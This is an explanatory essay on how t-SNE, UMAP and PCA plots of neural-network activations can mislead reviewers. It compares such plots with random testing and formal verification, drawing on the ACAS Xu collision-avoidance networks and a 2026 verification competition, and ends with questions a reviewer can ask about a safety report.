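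A model may fail a substitution test because the plot has left out something the model uses, or because the reduced vectors are unlike any it normally receives. Success is easier to interpret. If the model behaves the same way on two numbers per token as on thousands, those two numbers contain what it needed from that layer for the inputs tested.

### Plotted points, new inputs and all inputs

Trustworthiness, continuity, stress and the scores for individual dots describe only the points in the plot. Excellent scores for a t-SNE plot of 10,000 prompts don't apply to a new prompt, which has no position in the plot. Liu and colleagues' method can give it one by freezing the other dots, but a researcher would still have to check whether that position was accurate. PCA makes this check easier because the plane stays fixed. A researcher can project new activation vectors onto it and measure the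 errors on data that wasn't used to choose the plane.

Fresh random samples also support a claim about the whole distribution they are drawn from. If the original and simplified models agree on all of m independent inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about 3/m of all inputs from the same source. Friedman and colleagues used test sets of 20,000 bracket sequences, so perfect agreement on one set would limit disagreement to about 0.015%. The limit would apply only to sequences generated in the same way. The four-dimensional model agreed almost perfectly with the original on sequences from one source but often disagreed on sequences from another.

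A claim about all inputs requires a proof. The rule that a linear projection never lengthens a distance holds for every input. A similar guarantee about the network's behaviour requires two bounds. If every input produces an activation vector within a distance e of the plotted plane, and the rest of the network magnifies any change in that vector by at most a factor of L, then replacing the vector with its projection changes the output by at most L × e.

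Explained variance doesn't give e, because e is a maximum over every possible input. L is usually hard to bound tightly too. If we know only that each layer can at most double a change, 60 layers could magnify it by as much as 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

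## How reviewers read these plots and where they go wrong

Researchers can measure how much a plot distorts the data, but a reviewer usually has to draw conclusions from the plot alone. The evidence about how people interpret plots is weaker than the evidence about the plots themselves. Most of it comes from surveys of published papers, small sets of interviews and experiments with students, so it applies only indirectly to reviewers of AI models.

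### What 136 papers used their plots for

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines how researchers choose and use projections. The team searched the major visualisation journals and conferences for papers published since 2008, when t-SNE appeared, and kept 136 that used a projection to analyse data. These papers come from visual analytics, a field that develops interactive charts for exploring data, so their writers should understand projections better than most scientists do. Hyeon Jeon also led *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, the review of 133 papers on reliability.

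Two coders sorted the uses into seven tasks. The team judged from earlier benchmarks and user studies that t-SNE and UMAP suit three of them: finding a point's neighbours, finding clusters and finding outliers. PCA and MDS, they judged, suit the other four: comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters and the separation of known classes. The team counts a paper as misusing a method if it applies the method to a task the method doesn't suit.

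t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers and UMAP in 31. t-SNE accounted for the largest number of misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate. Jeon and colleagues put the rate for PCA and MDS at around 50%, so the rate for UMAP must be at least about that high. Papers mostly chose well for the three tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP. They did much worse on the other four because they often used t-SNE and UMAP for those too.

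The study's leading example of misuse is reading the distance between clusters as a measure of similarity, though it doesn't rank the errors by frequency. The t-SNE algorithm doesn't try to preserve that distance. Suppose a t-SNE plot of a model's activation vectors shows one island of prompts about poisons, another about medicines and a third about cooking. If the poison island is closer to the medicine island than to the cooking island, a reader may conclude from the plot that the model represents poisons more like medicines than like cooking.

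More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Others called t-SNE a "default option" or said it was faithful to the data, even when they used it for something it distorts. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex. Non-convexity is actually a reason to expect instability, since a non-convex problem can have many local minima, and the plot may depend on where the dots start.

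The review is good evidence that published researchers often use these plots to look for information the plots don't reliably contain. It is much weaker evidence about how often they reach false conclusions, because the team judged whether each method suited its task but did not check the conclusions against the original data. The coders' initial agreement was also only moderate, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. The classification may also be too lenient, because it counts looking for outliers as a proper use of t-SNE, although Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't place an outlier far from the other dots.

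### Why the misuse persists

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who regularly use these plots, six from visual analytics and six from other fields, including chemistry and bioinformatics. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Five said fellow researchers had recommended t-SNE or UMAP. One participant said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

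Three participants used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. Even someone who fully understands UMAP's limits could have this motive. Jeon and colleagues attribute the misuse mainly to a lack of knowledge, but 12 interviews are too few to show whether ignorance or the wish to avoid criticism matters more. Peer reviewers also share responsibility, since every misuse in the survey had passed review.

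The team then asked eight specialists in projection methods why the misuse continues. All eight agreed that it does, but this adds little to the evidence because the team had recruited them from people who had written about the problem, and the interviewer described the misuse before asking why it persists.

Five of them blamed software, because t-SNE and UMAP come in polished, well-maintained libraries and the alternatives are hard to find and run. Two said that the survey papers meant to teach good practice are too difficult for beginners. Two suspected that people are drawn to well-separated clusters. On software, Jeon and colleagues reply that libraries for other projections and for distortion scores already exist, so the problem may be that few people have heard of them.

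Written warnings have not solved the problem. Influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019, and both warn against trusting the large-scale layout of a plot. When Jeon and colleagues excluded earlier papers, they found a similar pattern of misuse. The guides may still have helped some readers, because nobody knows how much misuse there would have been without them.

### How accurately people find clusters

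*Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested 60 participants, nearly all graduate students, on 96 plots made by applying 12 projection methods to eight datasets. In the first task, every dot was grey, and participants drew a loop around each group they took to be a separate cluster. Xia and colleagues then compared the loops with the known classes in the data.

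With UMAP, 89% of the dots inside the loops belonged to the class that best matched the loop, and the loops captured 89% of all the dots correctly. With t-SNE, both figures were 85%. These were the best results among the 12 methods. In another task, participants circled the cluster that contained a highlighted point. Xia and colleagues chose points near the edge of a cluster, yet 86% of the circled dots were correct with UMAP and 85% with t-SNE. Linear projections did better when participants picked the densest cluster.

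This is good evidence that people can use t-SNE and UMAP to find clusters that exist. But Xia and colleagues chose only datasets whose classes looked separate in at least one projection, so the experiment can't show how often people see clusters in data that have none. The datasets were also small, with at most 1,083 points and 194 dimensions.

The settings were favourable too. Before the main experiment, 20 other students, who knew the number and sizes of the true classes, compared five settings for each method that needed tuning and voted for the plot that best showed the cluster structure. For t-SNE, they chose a perplexity of 5 for three datasets, 15 for two and 40 for three. Someone exploring a new model can't choose the perplexity this way, because they don't know what the plot ought to show.

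Jeon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are good for finding outliers, but none of its four tasks asked participants to find outliers. Assigning a point to its cluster is a different skill from noticing that a point belongs to no cluster.

Expertise seems to make people's judgements more consistent. *DumbleDR* (2021) describes an experiment in which Lewis and van der Maaten showed people nine plots at a time and asked them to pick two good ones and a bad one. The participants knew little about the original data. Their choices varied widely, but the more expert participants agreed with one another more.

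The experts could agree and still be wrong, because they may share a taste for the same kind of picture. Doh, Jeon and colleagues (*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, 2025) report a user study that confirmed a bias towards visually interesting projections over faithful ones. Jeon and colleagues summarise its finding as a preference for clearly separated classes or clusters. This preference favours t-SNE and UMAP even when they exaggerate the separation.

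### Distortion, settings, selection and inference

A reader can reach a wrong conclusion because of the projection method, its settings, the choice of which plot to publish, or their own reasoning. These causes need different remedies.

t-SNE itself introduced the error when it turned Li and Mossel's circle into an open curve. A careful reader could not have detected this from the plot alone, but could have by comparing the plot with the original distances. In the Hydra plot, the settings caused the extra cluster of nerve cells, which disappeared at a higher perplexity. Readers can't investigate this kind of error without knowing the settings, and Jeon and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they examined omitted them.

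Selective presentation is harder to detect. Eight of the 12 practitioners whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated groups. Four of the 12 had adjusted settings without understanding what the settings did. The interviews are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, eight out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

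But it is easy to see why the practice is risky. Suppose a dataset contains no real groups, and each setting has a 5% chance of producing a plot with two convincing ones. If the outcomes were independent, someone who tried 20 settings would have a 64% chance of finding at least one such plot:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Plots of the same data tend to resemble one another, so the real chance would probably be lower. Still, a reader who sees only the published plot can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the twentieth. Researchers can prevent this error by choosing the settings with a fixed rule or publishing every plot they made.

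Readers can reason badly from an accurate plot, for example by taking a real gap between two groups of activation vectors as proof that the model uses that gap. A better projection would not correct this mistake, because even the original distances don't show whether the model uses the gap.

### Plots as a check on what a network has learned

Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that used t-SNE or UMAP plots of a network's activations to check that the network was extracting the right features. The reasoning is that if a network has learned to tell classes apart, it should give them different activation vectors, so the classes should appear in different places on the plot. The list is a set of examples, so it doesn't show what share of all papers use plots this way.

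They also tested the reasoning informally. They trained VGG11, an image network, on the MNIST digits and used t-SNE and UMAP to plot the activations of its last convolutional layer at four points in training. The network was over 90% accurate at three of these points and 72% accurate at the other. Colleagues who were shown the plots identified the 72% point about half the time.

Guessing would succeed one time in four, so the plots may have helped a little. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of people, which the paper gives only as "various coworkers". If everyone had guessed at random, five or more out of ten people would have been right about 8% of the time, and ten or more out of 20 about 1.4% of the time. The paper also doesn't describe how the colleagues saw the plots or what they knew beforehand. Everyone judged the same four networks, so even a hundred colleagues'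 answers would have measured only how readable this one set of plots was.

The test also can't separate errors caused by t-SNE or UMAP from errors caused by plotting only one layer. VGG11 processes the output of its last convolutional layer further before it gives an answer. A partly trained network might separate the digits well at that layer but answer badly because its later layers haven't learned to use the separation. Even a faithful plot would then make a poor network look good. The result is therefore a reason not to judge a network's accuracy from one layer, whether or not t-SNE and UMAP distorted these activations.

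To study how researchers evaluate visual tools for machine learning, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers that introduced interactive tools to help people understand or improve models. Sixteen used t-SNE or a similar projection. Only two of the 52 seemed to acknowledge that such projections can mislead, and both deliberately avoided them.

All 52 papers included a case study in which someone used the tool and drew conclusions about a model or its data. In most, the main evidence that these conclusions were useful was an expert's opinion. Only 19 papers described or measured how acting on a conclusion affected the model or its training, and only eight measured how well people performed with the tool.

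Many papers also tested their tools on famous datasets and reported that they revealed known patterns. This is a weak test, because someone who already knows the pattern will probably recognise it even in a mediocre plot. It doesn't show whether the tool would mislead someone about an unfamiliar model.

Subramonyam and Hullman chose only 52 of 76 eligible papers for their survey, none published after 2022. After an initial joint exercise, only one of them coded each paper. They also didn't check whether the 16 papers that used projections drew false conclusions from them. Their stronger finding is that few of the papers contain the evidence needed to check this.

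### Letting software choose the projection

If people choose projections badly, software could choose for them, a proposal Jeon and colleagues discuss without fully endorsing. Automation would help beginners and save everyone from trying one setting after another. But people who never make these choices may not learn how the methods differ, and would then be less able to spot a bad plot in someone else's paper.

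Jeon and colleagues prefer a compromise in which software handles repetitive work, such as adjusting the settings, and warns about unsuitable choices, while the user makes the final decisions. They also suggest giving language models reliable information about projections, because some researchers already ask these models for advice. They have not tested either idea and say the best level of automation is unknown.

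*DumbleDR* aims to model people's preferences to recommend projections. If people prefer plots with clean clusters to more faithful plots, a system trained on their preferences could learn the same bias. A system that optimises a distortion score would avoid that, but distortion scores often disagree, so someone would still have to decide which score is relevant to the claim.

I think automation is most promising as a remedy for selective presentation. If software picks the plot's settings by a published rule, a researcher can't keep adjusting them until the plot looks good. Automation would help less with errors of reasoning, because a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from a well-chosen plot.

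### The defence that experienced users treat plots as hypotheses

Defenders of these plots often say that experienced users treat them only as sources of hypotheses and test the hypotheses by other means. Damrich and Hamprecht warn UMAP users against overconfidence in its plots and recommend validating any insight by experiment.

Some researchers do not rely on a plot alone. Lu and colleagues tested the hypothesis from their PCA plot by steering the models. Rathore and colleagues, whose tool TopoAct is in Subramonyam and Hullman's survey, used PCA to check structures they had found by a different method. They also described observations as speculative.

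But the defence doesn't fit all published work. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviews how researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use projections. It finds that they often use the plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. The 45 papers on Draganov and Dohn's list also used plots to check networks, which is closer to verification than to exploration.

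It is less clear how much harm this has done. Researchers in those four fields use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, so the rates of misuse found in visual analytics may not apply to them. One specialist whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed said that false positives are "undoubtedly occurring somewhere at this very moment", but this was an opinion, not a count of false findings. Some papers that used a plot as confirmation may also have had other evidence for the claim.

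The defence also doesn't account for hypotheses that a plot never suggests. A careful researcher who started from the PCA plot in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment could have tested for the easy feature, found it and never thought to look for the hard one.

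## When a plot can settle a claim about a model

A plot can settle some claims even though it discards most of the data. A hollow sphere projects to a filled disc, so the disc doesn't show whether the original shape is hollow. But a reader who knows that the disc has a radius of 1 and came from a linear projection can conclude that every point of the original shape lies within 1 unit of the line through the disc's centre perpendicular to the page.

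### The criterion

A plot is an adequate view for a claim if the claim has the same truth value for everything compatible with the plot. A dataset or model is compatible with a plot if it could have produced that plot, given what the reader knows about the method. The argument for this criterion has three premises:

1. A reader who relies on a plot has only the picture and some background facts, such as the method and the number of original dimensions.
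2. Since the plot discards information, more than one original usually fits both the picture and the background facts.
3. If the claim is true of one such original and false of another, a reader who accepts the claim because of the plot would accept it in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them.

A view can therefore verify a claim by itself only if it is adequate. An adequate view is enough because the actual original is one of those compatible with the plot, so whatever is true of all of them is true of it.

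A plot that can't settle a claim by itself can settle it when the reader knows relevant facts from another source. Someone who knows that a plotted shape is either a hollow sphere or a hollow cube can tell from a round outline that it is the sphere. Similarly, someone who knows that a dataset has only 50 dimensions can rule out the most extreme of the impostor datasets that Bergam and colleagues constructed for t-SNE.

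The criterion is stricter than most scientific evidence can meet. For exploration, it is enough that a plot makes a claim more likely. But to judge how much more likely, a reader needs to know how often such a plot would appear if the claim were false, and for most plots nobody knows this. Random tests do provide this figure, so a weaker version of the criterion applies to them, which ignores any possibility under which the observed result would occur less than 5% of the time.

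### Separation in a linear projection

Suppose a linear projection sends each activation vector x to the position y = Wx, where W is a fixed table of numbers with two rows. On the page, a straight line separates the dots of two classes, so that a · y > c for every dot of one class and a · y < c for every dot of the other. Since

a · (Wx) = (Wᵀa) · x

the same inequalities hold in the original space, where the direction Wᵀa takes the place of a. A flat boundary therefore separates the original vectors too.

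The rule also covers infinite sets. If the projections of two sets don't overlap, the sets don't overlap either, because a shared point would project to a shared position. But two sets whose projections overlap may still have no point in common, because points at the same position can differ in any direction that the projection discards. In the 200-dimensional example, the two classes formed a single round cloud on a PCA plot even though one coordinate separated them almost perfectly.

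This reasoning doesn't work for t-SNE, which has no fixed W. The position of each dot depends on all the other points and on the starting layout, so a line on the plot corresponds to no particular boundary in the original space. Suppose three tight clusters lie at 0, 10 and 20 along a straight line in the original space, with the outer two in class A and the middle one in class B. No flat boundary can separate the two classes. But at ordinary settings the affinities between the clusters are practically zero, so t-SNE may place the clusters at the corners of a triangle, where a straight line can separate A from B.

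Overlap in a t-SNE plot is equally inconclusive. Bergam and colleagues proved that any plot t-SNE can produce from n points is also a possible plot of n almost equidistant points. A flat boundary can separate any group of equidistant points from the rest, as a plane can separate any one or two corners of a regular tetrahedron from the others. Any t-SNE plot, however mixed its colours, could therefore have come from linearly separable classes if the original space has at least n − 1 dimensions.

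### What one pixel of a slice can prove

A single pixel of another colour inside a region refutes the claim that a classifier's prediction never changes there. A slice in one colour doesn't prove the claim, because a model could give the same predictions on the plane and different ones everywhere else. Real networks seldom behave this way, but ruling it out takes some knowledge of the network beyond the slice. Decision maps, whose pixels are also real evaluations of the model, can likewise refute the claim but not prove it.

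### Are these 5,000 activation vectors linearly separable?

Suppose 5,000 vectors come from one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so each has 7,168 numbers, and the two classes are prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. If a straight line separates the classes on a PCA plot, a hyperplane separates them in the original 7,168-dimensional space. One dot may hide another on the plot, so it's safer to calculate a · y for every vector and check which side of the line it falls on.

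If the classes overlap on the plot, a standard optimisation program can check whether they are linearly separable in the original space. It searches for a direction w and a number b such that w · x + b is at least 1 for every vector x in one class and at most −1 for every vector x in the other. Apart from rounding errors, the program either finds such a pair or proves that none exists.

But when there are more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can almost always separate the classes, even if the 5,000 labels are random. Linear separability in the original space is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model represents refusal.

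Separation on a PCA plot is better evidence, because PCA chooses its plane without looking at the labels. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that straight lines can divide 5,000 dots in a plane into two labelled classes in only about 25 million ways. The dots can be labelled in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵, so a line has practically no chance of separating labels assigned by coin toss. If a line does separate two classes of prompt, the labels must be related to the plotted activations, though the connection may be something as superficial as prompt length.

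This argument fails if a researcher used the labels to choose the axes. A plot whose horizontal axis is the direction of a fitted linear classifier can separate random labels as cleanly as real ones. In that case, the plot is informative only if it shows vectors that were not used to fit the classifier.

### Does the model rarely fail on its deployment data?

No plot of activation vectors answers this question, but a simple test on random inputs can. Let p be the share of deployment inputs on which the model fails. If someone draws n inputs independently from deployment, the chance that the model fails on none of them is

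(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 250,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.000012. With 95% confidence, then, the model fails on fewer than 0.0012% of deployment inputs, or about one in 83,000. Even with five failures, the bound would be only 0.0042%.

The bound is the same for any model size and number of input dimensions, but it depends on how the tester chose the inputs and recognised failures. If 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind missing from the tests, the overall failure rate could be slightly over 1%. If the tester notices only half the failures, the bound doubles. Even a low rate can mean many failures. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could fail 120 times a day without exceeding 0.0012%.

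A decision map of 500 by 500 pixels, the size Wang and Telea used, also evaluates the model 250,000 times. But it gives no such bound, because its inputs aren't a random sample of deployment data. They all lie on one bent surface through the input space, and almost no real inputs lie on it. A model could be right everywhere on that surface and wrong everywhere else, so a map that shows no errors is compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100%. Adding pixels only samples the same surface more finely.

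It may not even be clear what counts as a failure on the map, because its artificial inputs may have no correct label.

### Does any input in this region trigger the unsafe output?

This claim covers every input in the region, including any that a hostile user might find, so random tests can't establish it. If one part in a trillion of the region triggers the unsafe output, 250,000 random tests have about a one in 4 million chance of finding it, but a user who searches deliberately may find it quickly. Slices can't establish the claim either, since a random slice through a small colour photograph can make a flat decision boundary look about 39 times as far away as it is.

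Formal verification avoids the problem by calculating with whole regions of inputs instead of individual ones. In its simplest form, called interval bound propagation, a program goes through the network layer by layer and records the lowest and highest value each number could take.

For example, suppose a network takes one number x and has two neurons. The first computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the network outputs their sum. The claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so the output must be between 0 and 2. This interval is too wide to prove the claim. The true outputs range only from 0 to 1, because the two neurons can't both be positive at once.

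The program therefore splits the region at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always 0, and the output again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover the region, so the claim holds for every input in it.

Larger networks need more splits and shapes that enclose the outputs more tightly than intervals do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools that competed to prove or refute claims about networks. One of them, CORA, encloses the outputs in a zonotope, a linear projection of a high-dimensional box. Unlike intervals, a zonotope can represent that one output falls as another rises.

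### A plot of an enclosure

A two-dimensional plot of an enclosure, a set that contains all of a network's possible outputs, can support a proof. Suppose a network scores five options and chooses the one with the lowest score, and the claim is that it never chooses option 1 for any input in a region. A program computes an enclosure of the outputs for that region, and the plot shows it with option 1's score on the horizontal axis and option 2's on the vertical axis.

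The network can choose option 1 only if option 1's score is no higher than option 2's, which happens only on or above the diagonal. If the whole enclosure appears below the diagonal, the network never chooses option 1, because every possible output is in the enclosure, every point of the enclosure lands inside the plotted shape, and option 2 has the lower score everywhere in that shape. The plot is enough to settle this claim even though it leaves out three of the five scores.

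A plot of 250,000 sampled outputs might look almost the same, but it could not verify that no output lies above the diagonal, because an output that nobody sampled could lie there. The enclosure contains every possible output, so if it stays below the line, every output does too. It also includes points the network cannot produce, which could make the check fail when the claim is true but could not make it pass when the claim is false.

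If the plotted enclosure crosses the diagonal, the plot does not settle the claim. The part above the diagonal may contain none of the model's actual outputs, or some other option may always beat option 1 there. The program can then split the region further, or someone can plot option 1 against a different option.

SobolBox, another tool in the competition, shows the risk of relying on samples. It searches for extreme outputs and, if none of those it finds violates a claim, reports that the claim holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In a benchmark of 21 claims about image generators, SobolBox gave two wrong answers, apparently by accepting claims for which other tools had found counterexamples.

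### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test of formal verification concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

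Engineers often draw this advice as a view from above. Each pixel shows the network's advice for an intruder at that position. The picture varies the intruder's distance and direction but fixes its heading and both speeds. With 100 settings for each of the three fixed inputs, a single network would have a million such pictures.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes a picture of this kind and warns that it is based on a finite set of samples, so the network might still give wrong advice on other inputs. The paper makes the same point about an earlier certification method that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every simulation had gone well, the random-test bound would have allowed about two failures per million similar encounters.

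Their program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample by treating the network as a set of equations. Each of the 300 neurons outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once every neuron is fixed in one of these two states, the remaining equations are linear and a standard method can solve them. But there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states, so Reluplex starts with values that may break the neurons' rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits the search into a neuron's two states only if that neuron needs repair five times. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

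Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on almost all of them:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
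| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The network gives the expected advice throughout a particular region (four properties, one network each) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises only that or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

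The counterexample to the last property was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex also measured how close some inputs were to a change of advice. For one arbitrary input, it found that changing each of the five numbers by at most 0.05 could alter the advice, and proved that changes of at most 0.025 could not. A slice could have shown a change of advice within 0.05, but it could not have proved that there was none within 0.025.

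Reluplex's proofs could be wrong because it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error don't guarantee a correct answer.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

The 2026 competition included the same ten properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. The tools α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property and ran out of time on five cases. The computers were different, so the software doesn't account for the whole improvement.

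The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million. The tools can't necessarily settle every claim about VGG16, and they often fail on much smaller networks. On two classifiers of small photographs, with 2.5 million and 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 80% of the cases. Across the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%.

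The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13. The counts range from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer reports a bug in how it output counterexamples. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a report that none exists is much harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. Until then, agreement between several independent tools is stronger evidence than one tool's answer.

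### The objection that proofs don't reach frontier models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has over 11,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. It is also a transformer, a type of network that is especially hard to verify, so one benchmark in the competition uses two vision transformers with only two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. These tools can't prove whether any prompt can make such a model produce instructions for a weapon.

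This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't make a plot a better substitute, because the same plot is still compatible with both answers. A developer can instead make a weaker claim that the evidence supports, such as a bound on the failure rate for random deployment prompts, and report the results of a deliberate search for harmful prompts.

It may also be possible to verify part of a larger system. In a benchmark called safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vector. One version detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark generates variations of each sentence, draws a box around the resulting vectors, and tests whether verification tools can prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produces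 the vectors, and a new wording may produce a vector outside the box. But this kind of proof could still be useful for a small filter that screens the inputs or activations of a large model.

### The objection that a specification may miss the point

A proof covers only the properties someone specified, so it can miss a problem that a person might notice in a plot. For example, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these collision-avoidance networks had checked individual pieces of advice, although the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice, in which each piece changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran analysed these sequences and found cases in which aircraft collided while following the networks' advice, which proofs about individual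 pieces of advice had not ruled out.

A specification can also be too strict. Reluplex refuted the second property in the table for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the violations later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

The objection is right that verification needs people to look for the right claims, and plots can help them do so. An isolated patch of "strong left" inside a region marked "clear of conflict" would be an obvious reason to write a new property. But this supports using plots to find claims, not to establish that they are true. Bak and Tran found the collisions with a broader formal analysis that worked backwards from unsafe states of a simplified version of the system.

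### The objection that a plot with an error bound may be enough

Some plots come with a guarantee about what they leave out, and for some claims that is all a reader needs. Suppose a linear projection plots 5,000 vectors and none of them lies more than e from the plotted plane. If two dots are a distance D apart on the page, the original vectors are at least D and at most

√(D² + 4e²)

apart, because the parts that the plot leaves out can differ by at most 2e. With D = 3 and e = 1, the true distance is between 3 and 3.61. The plot and the value of e together settle the claim that these two vectors are less than 4 apart. Explained variance can't replace e here, but anyone with the vectors can calculate e directly.

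A coloured map can also settle a claim if its error is bounded. One set of networks in the competition has only two inputs, each between −2 and 2, so a flat plot can cover the entire input space. On a grid of 500 by 500 pixels, no input is more than 0.0057 from the centre of a pixel. If the network's output changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the output at any input is within 0.057 of the output at the nearest pixel centre. So if the output at every pixel centre is at least 0.06 above a safety threshold, every input is safe.

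This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The same guarantee for five inputs over the same range would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ grid points. A 500 by 500 slice through that space would leave almost all of it unchecked. Formal verification tools can handle the five-input collision-avoidance networks because they check whole regions at once.

A plot can settle a claim about a model if the plot's error has a worst-case bound and the claim would still hold with an error that large. A distortion score for the whole plot doesn't give such a bound, because it averages over many points. A substitution test, which runs the model on the reduced vectors, comes closer to testing the model's behaviour, but its result applies only to the inputs tested unless they are a random sample of the inputs the claim covers.

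### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a developer's safety report includes a UMAP plot of 5,000 activation vectors. Harmful and harmless prompts form two separate islands, and the caption says that the model recognises harmful requests. A reviewer could ask:

1. What exactly is the claim, and which inputs does it cover? The caption could mean that these 5,000 vectors fall into two groups, that the model seldom misses a harmful request in deployment, or that no harmful request can get past it. The plot doesn't establish any of these, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

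2. Could the plot look the same if the claim were false? The harmful prompts may all come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. The islands might then reflect a difference in length or style, and a politely worded harmful request might land among the harmless prompts.

3. How did the developer choose the axes, the settings and the plot? A method that used the labels may separate even random ones. Many practitioners adjust the settings until the groups look distinct, so the reviewer should ask for the rule that selected this plot or for all the plots that the developer made.

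4. In which direction can the method err? A linear projection can hide a difference but can't create a gap between groups. A sample can miss failures, while an enclosure can include outputs that never occur. UMAP can both exaggerate a gap and hide one, so neither the presence nor the absence of islands is conclusive.

5. Is there an error bound, and does it cover the worst case? An average over the plotted vectors may conceal a few badly misplaced ones, and it doesn't apply to new prompts.

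6. What happened when the developer tested the claim without the plot? For the vectors, this could mean fitting a linear classifier and testing it on prompts from a different source. For deployment, it means counting failures on a random sample of real requests. For the claim that nothing gets through, it means a proof where one is possible, and otherwise a report of how hard people tried to find a counterexample and what they found.
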